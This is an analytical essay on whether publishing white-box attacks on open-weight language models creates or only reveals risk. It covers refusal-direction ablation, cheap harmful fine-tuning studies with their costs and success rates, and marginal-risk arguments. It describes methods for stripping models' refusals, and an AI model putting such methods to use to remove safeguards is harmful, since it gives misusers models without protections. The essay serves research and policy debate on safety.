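# Whether white-box attacks reveal or create the fragility of open-weight safety

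## Open weights, safety training and white-box attacks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released language models this way. Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Researchers who study the internals of these models have found and published simple ways to switch off the refusals. Whether publishing these methods does harm depends partly on how a model comes to refuse and what its developer can still do after releasing the weights.

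### Weights, activations and refusals

A language model is a network of processing units arranged in layers. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer predicts the next piece of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between these units. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed until someone changes them. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A question about yoga and one about explosives pass through the same weights but produce different activations. Researchers study those differences to work out how the model represents a request.

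A model's weights are stored as a file. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters in a file of just over 60 gigabytes. It fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Most open-weight releases include neither the training data nor the training code, which is why Bengio and colleagues avoid the looser term "open source". Someone who downloads the file cannot repeat the original training, but can run the model and change it.

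Developers train a model in stages and teach it to refuse requests late in the process. In pre-training, the model learns about chemistry, programming and whatever else appears in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they dislike. Many also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. OpenAI used post-training to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content and to resist attempts to get round those refusals.

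*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Safety training largely leaves this knowledge in place and teaches the model when to withhold it, so a refusal to answer a question about a pathogen is poor evidence that the model lacks the answer. A different safeguard is to keep some dangerous material out of the pre-training data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity text for gpt-oss, so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it.

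### What a developer gives up at release

On a hosted service, refusals are one safeguard among several. Every request sent through an app or programming interface passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can screen requests and answers with filters, which are separate programs that look for harmful content, and can watch for patterns of abuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also lists rate limits, revoking a user's access, updating the safeguards and, as a last resort, discontinuing the model. All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model, which it cannot do once a user has downloaded a copy.

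Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove. A developer may ship them with the weights, but whoever runs the model can choose not to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such add-ons as trivial to disable, though still of some use against accidents and unsophisticated users. Monitoring and account bans are lost too, because the developer can't see how a copy on a private machine is used, and running it requires no account.

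Losing the ability to patch a model is perhaps more serious. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version's responses were excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. Casper and colleagues compare that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not recall. OpenAI had warned at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. Hosting sites can still remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but removal doesn't affect copies people already have.

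*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, states that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply once the weights are released. Filtering the training data, which the paper also recommends, has lasting effects too, so the claim is slightly too strong, but it holds for anything the model did learn. This is why the durability of refusals matters much more for a downloaded model than for a hosted one. If a hosted model wrongly answers a request, a filter may catch the answer, and the developer can ban the user and fix the fault. A downloaded model has no further safeguard unless the person running it installs one.

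Closed models are also vulnerable. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its guardrails. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusals across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least patch these models.

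Developers have reasons to release weights despite losing control over how they are used. People can adapt an open-weight model to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and can run it without sending sensitive data to anyone. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, which releases such models, argues that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it and that open weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. Some research on models' internals also requires the weights. For example, outsiders could discover how refusals work because developers had given them the weights, the same access that an attacker needs.

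### Three kinds of attack

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, requires only the ability to send the model text, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out. The attacker rewords or disguises a request until the model answers it, without changing the weights. Hosted and downloaded models are both vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A developer who hosts the model can train it against a known jailbreak, but attackers then look for another.

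Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Companies use it to adapt models to their own work. An attacker can use it to remove a model's refusals by training it on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. The attacker needs either the weights or a hosted fine-tuning service with weak checks, as well as suitable examples, computing power and some skill in training models. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite work in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect.

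The remaining route is an interpretability attack. Interpretability is the study of how models represent things internally, and the attacker starts from one of its findings, for example that a certain pattern in the activations accompanies refusals. The attacker then suppresses that pattern, either while the model runs or by permanently changing the weights. This requires the weights and a view of the activations, which ordinary hosted access does not provide, but no examples of harmful answers or further training of the model.

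Researchers call an attack white-box if it uses a model's weights or internal activations, not only its inputs and outputs. The term covers both interpretability attacks and fine-tuning a downloaded model. Either can produce a stripped model, which is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed. The person who made it can then share it with people who could not have made it themselves.

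White-box and prompt attacks overlap. Some jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish that attackers find using an open model's weights and then add to a request. Because such a string is just text, an attacker can also try it on a closed model, though it may not work.

### The refusal direction

The interpretability attack at the centre of the dispute comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models harmful and harmless requests and compared the average activations each set produced. The activations at any one point in the network form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space with many dimensions. The average for harmful requests is at one position and the average for harmless requests is at another, and the line between them gives a direction. A refusal direction is a direction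 of this kind that largely controls whether the model refuses.

A difference between two averages might only be a by-product of refusing, so the researchers intervened on it. Erasing the pattern from the activations made models answer harmful requests they had previously declined, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the pattern added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The second test makes the finding persuasive as an account of refusal, because damage to a model might well break its refusals but is unlikely to make it fluently refuse harmless requests.

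"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports such a direction in each of the 13 open chat models tested. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and varied in their type of safety training. The weakness therefore looks like a general product of how developers trained models at the time, and is hard to blame on one company's carelessness.

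Erasing the refusal direction from a model's activations while it runs takes some specialist work each time. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single edit to the weights, now called abliteration, has the same effect permanently, because the edited model can no longer produce activations along that direction. Anyone can then run it like any other downloaded model, without knowing what a refusal direction is.

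The pattern may also help explain some prompt attacks. In one small model, Qwen 1.8B, adding a near-gibberish string to harmful requests reduced activation along the refusal direction to roughly the level that harmless requests produce. Random strings of the same length left it high. One string in one model is weak evidence, as the authors acknowledge, but it suggests that a prompt attack and an edit to the weights can act on the same mechanism.

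The term "refusal direction" describes what the pattern does, not necessarily what it represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might stand for harm or danger, or for nothing that has a neat name. They present the paper as an existence proof and caution that the result may not extend to larger or proprietary models. Wei and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, had already weakened safety training by removing a small set of the model's components while preserving its usefulness.

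*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the later corrections to this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model under attack may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and related behaviour, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found distinct directions for them. Yet amplifying any of these directions made models refuse more in much the same way, even when requests were harmless. Erasing the safety-related direction made safety refusals collapse, but models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests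 that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. A single direction is therefore too simple a theory of refusal, but this does little to hinder an attacker, because the refusals that collapsed are the ones an attacker wants to remove.

The edit works on models that developers had released before this paper appeared, so in one sense the weakness was already in the weights. But a weakness is of no use to people who lack the skill or money to exploit it. Arditi and colleagues defended publication by arguing that fine-tuning could already remove these models' safety training, but they conceded that their own method, which took under five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, made this slightly easier. Whether work of this kind exposed a usable weakness or made the weakness usable depends on who could already remove the safety training, and at what cost.

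## The argument that publishing adds little risk

The researchers who found the refusal direction twice defended publishing it in 2024, and conceded more the second time. Both defences depend on how many people would have removed a model's refusals even without the publication.

### What the researchers wrote in 2024

In April 2024 the team previewed their results in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They wrote that they did not believe the method introduced "any new risks", because it was already widely known that cheap fine-tuning could remove a model's guardrails. In a passage on ethics near the end, they added that open chat models were already vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that the new method, though simpler and cheaper, was not the first to jailbreak a model through its weights. They also noted that the developers of all the chat models in the study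 had released the base models, which have no safety training.

The paper followed in June. Arditi and colleagues now acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open weights, though they did not believe that it substantially changed the risk of releasing them. They left the base models out of this passage and warned that, while the risk of misuse from the language models of 2024 might be fairly low, rapid progress could soon make it significant.

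The April claim fails if the method enables even one extra person to do harm. The June claim is easier to defend, but it depends on how much risk publishing adds, and the authors did not estimate how many more people would remove a model's safeguards or obtain a model without them.

The team also expected publication to do some good. In April they hoped it would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage sturdier safety training, and in June they added that policy needs a scientific consensus on the limits of current techniques. These hopes conflict slightly with the claim that the safeguards were "widely known" to be weak, because one more demonstration would teach little to people who already knew. Both can be true if attackers knew and policymakers had not yet taken it in, which is plausible. But the defence then depends on what would-be misusers knew, and neither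 text offers evidence of that. The scientific benefit, a better account of how refusal works, does not depend on who already knew about the weakness.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises: that removing refusals was already cheap, that this was widely known, that anyone motivated to misuse a model would have removed its refusals anyway, and that anyone who lacked the skill could download a copy with the refusals already removed. The researchers stated only the first two. The conclusion does not follow without the others, because few people may carry out an attack even if it is cheap and well known.

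Several groups published cheap ways to remove safety training by fine-tuning in 2023, so the premise about cost is well supported where money is concerned, but those methods also required skill. Someone with fifty dollars and no experience of training models could afford to fine-tune one and still be unable to do it, whereas the newer method involves no training.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful test of the premises about knowledge and motivation, although it concerns a related debate. It examines AI companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The companies reason that misusers would go to the rival anyway. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if misusers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing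 from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Much the same conditions apply to attack papers. Publishing one adds little risk only if would-be misusers already knew about fine-tuning, could do it, and would gain nothing extra from a second method. Williams and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who doesn't know which model is the most dangerous and settles for a famous one. Similarly, someone who has never come across the research on fine-tuning might hear about a much-discussed trick for switching off refusals.

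The premise about motivation also leaves out people who are neither determined nor harmless. A well-organised criminal group will learn to fine-tune a model if it has to, but a person with a passing grudge may give up after an hour. An easier method matters most to people like that. Neel Nanda, who supervised the research, later acknowledged that demand for an easier method was higher than he had expected.

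The point about base models is weaker than it may seem. A base model has not been trained to refuse requests or to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it receives, so getting a useful answer takes careful prompting or more training. A chat model stripped of its refusals keeps its training as an assistant. The point also does not apply when the developer releases only the chat model.

### What "reveals" can mean

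Defenders of research on white-box attacks often say that it reveals a weakness and does not create one. This can mean that the weakness existed before the paper, that people already knew about it, or that they would have exploited it just as much without the paper. Defenders can easily shift from one of these claims to another.

Few people dispute that the weakness exists, but we can conclude very little about harm from that. A flaw in a popular program, for example, harms nobody until someone finds it.

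It is harder to assess how much researchers already knew. They knew that fine-tuning removed refusals, and some had come close to finding the refusal direction. The team expanded the forum post after commenters discussed which parts were new. In the new version, they describe how Zou and colleagues (2023) had extracted directions for harmfulness and Rimsky and colleagues (2023) had extracted one for refusal. But by the same account, Rimsky's group could not use its direction to get past refusals when a model wrote free-form answers. This suggests that someone else would soon have found the attack, which supports the argument that publishing it added little risk. It also suggests that the earlier work lacked the part an attacker would want.

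Marginal risk is the expected harm that an act adds compared with what would have happened without it. Only the claim about exploitation implies that this risk is low. That claim is about what people would have done if the paper had not appeared, and the other two claims do not establish it. A hundred specialists may know of a weakness for years before someone publishes an easier method and thousands of people begin to exploit it. Conversely, a new attack may add almost no risk if it is hard to perform and stripped copies can already be downloaded for free.

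### Marginal risk as a sum over people

One can write the exploitation claim as a formula:

marginal risk = sum over groups of (N × Δp × h)

N is the number of would-be misusers in a group. Δp is how much publication changes each member's chance of getting a stripped model. h is the extra harm an average member would do with a stripped model rather than the next best alternative, such as a search engine or a jailbroken hosted model.

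Risk modellers have used a similar structure in other work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has separate scenarios for different classes of attacker, with attacks ranging from phishing to ransomware against small firms, and estimates the risk in each, first without AI and then with it. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), draws its starting estimates from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. Nobody appears to have published comparable estimates for the refusal-direction paper, so here the formula mainly shows which quantities the argument depends on.

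Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and do not alter weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine, professional teams can do so more thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have computing power and expertise comparable to those of the model's developer. For the two most capable tiers, Δp is close to zero because they could already remove a model's safeguards before the paper was published. People who say a serious adversary would have done it anyway are talking about these tiers, and they are probably right.

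But the sum also includes everyone else, and ordinary users are by far the largest group. Their chance of getting a stripped model depends on whether someone makes one for them. Most would do little harm with it, but a small average harm across a very large group can outweigh a larger average harm across a small group whose behaviour the paper does not change.

The formula also separates two reasons for thinking the risk was low in 2024. One is that Δp was small because removal was already easy, and the other is that h was small because the models could not help much with anything dangerous. Arditi and colleagues appeal to both, but the second gets weaker as models improve. A published method cannot be withdrawn, and if it keeps working, it will apply to models much more capable than those it was tested on. But someone else would probably have found the method within a few years, so publication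 may only have made the harm come sooner.

Publishing an attack may even reduce some of the risks. If a developer reads the paper and trains its next model to resist the attack, fewer people will get a version of that model stripped of its safeguards. The researchers hoped for this, but it doesn't change the weights that people have already downloaded.

### When one uploader is enough

For ordinary users, the argument depends mostly on the premise about downloads. If someone would have removed a model's safeguards and shared it anyway, a paper that makes removing them easier changes little for people who only download models.

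Whether someone would have stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result anyway depends on how many people are able to. Suppose, using invented figures, that each capable person has a 1 per cent chance of doing this to a particular model, and that publication raises the chance to 5 per cent. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one upload is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each person's chance and n is the number of capable people.

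| Capable people | Chance of an upload at 1% each | Chance of an upload at 5% each | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 46 |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | 54 |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

With 1,000 capable people, an upload is nearly certain whether or not the paper is published, but with 20, publication makes an unlikely upload likely. Publication raises the probability most at around 40 people. The increase is smaller with far more people, because an upload is already likely without the paper, and with very few, because an upload remains unlikely even after publication.

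To put these figures into the formula, suppose there are 10,000 ordinary would-be misusers, half of whom would find and run an uploaded copy. With 20 capable people, publication increases the number of people with a stripped model by about 2,300 on average (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.46). With 1,000 capable people, the increase is less than one. The same paper could therefore be nearly harmless in one setting and important in another, even if its effect on each capable person is the same.

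The setting probably depends on the model. Thousands of hobbyists can work with a small model that runs on a home computer. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from tampering with them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The premise about downloads is therefore weaker for larger models, which are generally more capable. A method that needs little computing power may also increase the number of people who can strip the safeguards from a large model. If publication raised that number from 20 to 200 and each person's chance to 5 per cent, an upload would go from unlikely to almost certain.

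The paper also affects how soon the first upload comes. If the invented percentages are chances per year, 1,000 capable people would produce a first upload after about five weeks without the paper and about one week with it. With 20 people, the average wait falls from about five years to about one. Most models are worth using for less than five years, so with 20 people the paper makes a real difference even if an upload would have come eventually. The wait also starts again with each new model, because each has to be stripped separately.

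The calculation probably overstates the certainty of an upload when many people are capable, because they do not decide independently. They read the same guides and use the same hosting sites, and a ban by one large site could discourage most of them at once. People also have to find an upload. GitHub told the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, that even for public content online "the default state is obscurity". Additional uploads may still matter after the first one, because one neglected file may supply almost nobody, while fifty that people discuss and recommend could supply a great many.

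### The marginal-risk framework

The idea of judging AI by the risk it adds was spreading when the researchers wrote their defence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set it out in February 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much releasing open models increases the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For instance, an open model might accurately describe a dangerous pathogen, but this adds little risk if the same description is on a public website.

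Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework with six steps. The analyst names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the defences already in place. Next, the analyst gives evidence that open models add to this risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The baseline can be the present state of the world or a hypothetical restricted release, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted release would be safe.

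When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases, and the contrast between them is relevant to the refusal paper. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been faking such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot using earlier techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models still made things worse, because someone could fine-tune one to depict a particular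 person and share it with people who had no expertise. The harm was already well known, yet it grew when the tools became easier to use. Both judgements apply to the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models and defences developed.

The framework's steps can be applied to papers about attacks, though it was not designed for them. The threat is a person who wants an open-weight model to stop refusing. The existing risk includes fine-tuning, base models and copies whose refusals others have already removed. Arditi and colleagues covered this existing risk briefly. They offered a judgement but no data on how much risk their own method would add, which is the most important step. Kapoor and colleagues had criticised alarming studies for failing to show an increase in risk. By the same standard, a reassuring statement is also incomplete if it does not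 measure the increase.

Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh added risk against added benefit, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only risks that people have already thought of. The same limits apply when deciding whether to publish an attack. A low marginal risk is a reason to publish, but the decision also depends on the paper's scientific value, which could be too small to justify even a low risk or large enough to justify a higher one.

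The NTIA adopted the approach in its July 2024 report on open weights, with support from many of the companies and civil society groups that had sent comments. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for equivalent closed models, and greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. It also had to come from future models and add to the risk from models whose weights were already public. The agency recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them, according to the accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024).

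In its report, the NTIA is more cautious about marginal risk than people who borrow the idea sometimes are. It said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another unsafe open model. It also admitted that most evidence comes from models that are already public, so proof of a serious risk might come only after the release that caused it. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even for someone who could predict perfectly how models will perform.

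### The drifting baseline

The NTIA's condition about future models makes practical sense because nobody can recall weights that are already public. For the same reason, each release becomes part of the baseline against which people judge the next one. Most of the criticism of marginal risk since 2024 is about this effect.

A 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, explains that a developer can compare a new model either with a world without modern AI or with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about saying which baseline they meant. If developers move to the second baseline, each model can look safe compared with the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*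 (2025) is stricter about open weights in particular, and calls comparing each release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it concluded that the models were not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard a moving target, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks without publishing comparable evaluations. Anyone assessing a later model could then include all of these models in the baseline.

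Attack papers can drift in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stripping a model's safeguards costs $3,200 and that five successive papers each halve the cost. The cost falls to $100, a 32-fold reduction, yet each research team could truthfully write that its method only halves a cost that was already modest. The later steps even appear less important, since the first paper saves $1,600 and the last saves $100.

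Whether the 32-fold price reduction does any harm depends on how many people gain access because of it. If $3,200 deterred almost nobody, or if stripped copies were already free to download, the five papers together add very little risk. If many would-be misusers could find $100 but not $3,200, the papers together add a lot, and one of them may account for most of it by bringing the price within reach. A series of minor steps can therefore add up to a major change, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that this happened with refusals.

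*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For attacks on refusals, the absolute measure is how many more people obtain a stripped model and what they do with it. "Half the previous cost" and "marginally lowers the bar" are both relative measures.

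The cost of stripping a model's safeguards can fall only so far. Once the computing costs five dollars, halving that saves $2.50 and is unlikely to change anybody's behaviour. Later papers can still matter if their methods require less skill or do less damage to the model. Model capability has no comparable limit, and although Tse and colleagues still recommend marginal-risk analysis, they warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound even when each release looks acceptable.

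Other industries use relative standards without this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the baseline can only become safer. The AI version tolerates a small increase each time, and these increases add up. A transport-style rule for attack papers would have blocked the refusal-direction paper, since its authors acknowledged making an attack easier. It would also have blocked much ordinary security research, which suggests that it is too strict for a field where publishing an attack can lead to a defence.

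### Is the comparison legitimate at all?

A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* objects to judging conduct by marginal risk. The author imagines a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic, and asks whether the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would make the first one's conduct acceptable. The author adds that a developer can keep each increase in marginal risk small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies each adding 1 per cent in a month together add 10 per cent.

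The post first assumed that with three to ten leading developers, each would add roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. A commenter replied with a deliberately simple example. In it, three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of making it safe, and the first to succeed decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. The author accepted that the original calculation was naive for risks this large.

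The reply corrects the arithmetic, but it also shows a limit of marginal risk. Each of the three developers could accurately say that withdrawing would reduce the danger by less than three points, yet together they create a danger of almost ninety. When any one of several people would be enough to cause a harm, their marginal contributions do not add up to the total. Similarly, no single one of the thousand capable uploaders makes much difference, because another would have uploaded a stripped model instead, yet ordinary users have these models only because uploaders provide them.

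Some courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that their own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway. A low marginal risk is therefore a weaker excuse than it first appears, at least for people who do the harmful thing themselves. The comparison applies only loosely to researchers who publish a finding about refusals, because they are further from the harm than a mine owner or an uploader and have a legitimate purpose.

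Most critics want to improve the marginal risk approach and keep using it. Williams and colleagues call it sensible in general, partly because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. But they worry that using competitors as the baseline lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. They found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such a baseline. OpenAI's framework included some protection against a race to the bottom. If the company lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, it would say so publicly and keep them stronger than the rival's. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether cumulative trends have changed the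 point at which a release is too dangerous.

The right baseline for judging attack papers depends on who is deciding. Someone choosing whether to publish a single result cannot undo earlier papers, so they can reasonably compare the world as it is with the world after publication. A conference, funder or research community that sets a policy for many papers is responsible for their combined effect, and should compare the present with a fixed point in the past. The drifting-baseline objection is therefore much stronger against a general rule that attacks on open-weight models are safe to publish than against Arditi and colleagues' decision to publish in 2024. For refusals, the natural fixed point is 2023, when removing them from an open-weight model generally meant fine-tuning it.

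## How cheaply safety training came off without interpretability

In October 2023, six months before the post on the refusal direction, three research groups separately reported that a little fine-tuning removes most of a chat model's safety training. Two more papers appeared before the end of the year. The claim that removal was already cheap and widely known rests mainly on this work.

### The 2023 fine-tuning studies

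The broadest test came from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*. They trained eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful questions paired with compliant answers. This took about one GPU hour, meaning one AI chip running for an hour. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions from categories left out of the training. The original models answered 0 to 25.5 per cent of these questions, and the retrained models answered at least 98 per cent.

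Meta used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe, but Yang and colleagues needed only 50 to raise the share of questions its 13-billion-parameter version answered from zero to 93 per cent. Although this further training was only in English, the model also answered 98.5 per cent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. The eight models kept most of their general skill. Their average scores across six standard tests ranged from 1 point lower to 2.6 points higher, although one model lost six points on a test of everyday physical knowledge.

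Yang and colleagues had a machine with eight data-centre chips but left the largest Llama 2 model for future work, citing hardware limits. In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, altered that model on a single GPU. They used a standard method to save memory, training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged. The work cost less than $200, including the training data, which consisted of about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs according to a later paper.

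Before fine-tuning, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of 783 harmful requests. Afterwards it refused five, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 62 to 63 per cent. On another set of requests, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of the time when given a simple jailbreak, so fine-tuning helped an attacker much more than the jailbreak did. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered model, the training data and the exact method. They evidently thought the details would still help some attackers, which is in tension with the claim that every serious attacker could already remove the safety training.

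The third October paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), used the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 80 per cent. These rates are lower than those in *Shadow Alignment* partly because the test was stricter. It counted an answer only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five scores for harm.

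Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless data. Training on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers raised the Llama model's rate of answering harmful requests from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent, and that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. People adapting models for their own work could therefore weaken the safety training without intending to, and probably without noticing. A model that answers one harmful request in six is far from one whose safety training has been removed, but the result gave developers strong reason to doubt that refusals would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

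The team altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, made it answer 88.8 per cent of harmful requests. In November 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples, as part of a testing exercise with OpenAI (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*). The altered model answered 56 of 59 harmful requests, though it at first refused 6 of 16 harder ones. They used an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B to write the training answers. So a copy of the best open-weight model of 2023 with its safety training removed already existed that autumn, and it was good enough to help attack a stronger closed model.

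OpenAI responded with filters on the training data. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reported that these filters blocked harmful training sets for GPT-4 but allowed harmless ones, which still raised the model's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5, as rated by the same kind of GPT-4 judge. The closed-model results are good evidence that researchers knew how fragile safety training was, but weaker evidence of the cost of attacking a model on one's own machine.

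| Study | Model | Training examples | Reported cost | Harmful requests answered, before and after | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, 7–13 billion parameters | 100 | 1 GPU hour | 0–25.5% → 98–99.5% | Average of six tests: −1.0 to +2.6 points |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 | Under $200 | 5% → 99.4% | MMLU: 62% → 63% |
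| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | – | 0.3% → 80.0% | – |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% | – |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (closed) | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% → 94.9% | MMLU: 82.0% → 81.3% |

The success rates are not strictly comparable, because each team used its own requests and its own definition of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues' main results concern safety and include no tests of general skill.

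### Badllama 3

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the same month as the post on the refusal direction. By July, Volkov had removed the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter model in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter model in 30 minutes, using a single GPU (*Badllama 3*, 2024). Volkov works at Palisade Research, as did two of the three people who had attacked Llama 2-Chat 70B.

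Those times depend on newer methods. With standard fine-tuning, removing the smaller model's safety training took 5 minutes and cost less than 50 cents, while the larger model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The smaller model's safety training could also be removed for free in half an hour on an online computing service. By comparison, Volkov estimates that training an earlier 65-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch took more than 100 GPU-years.

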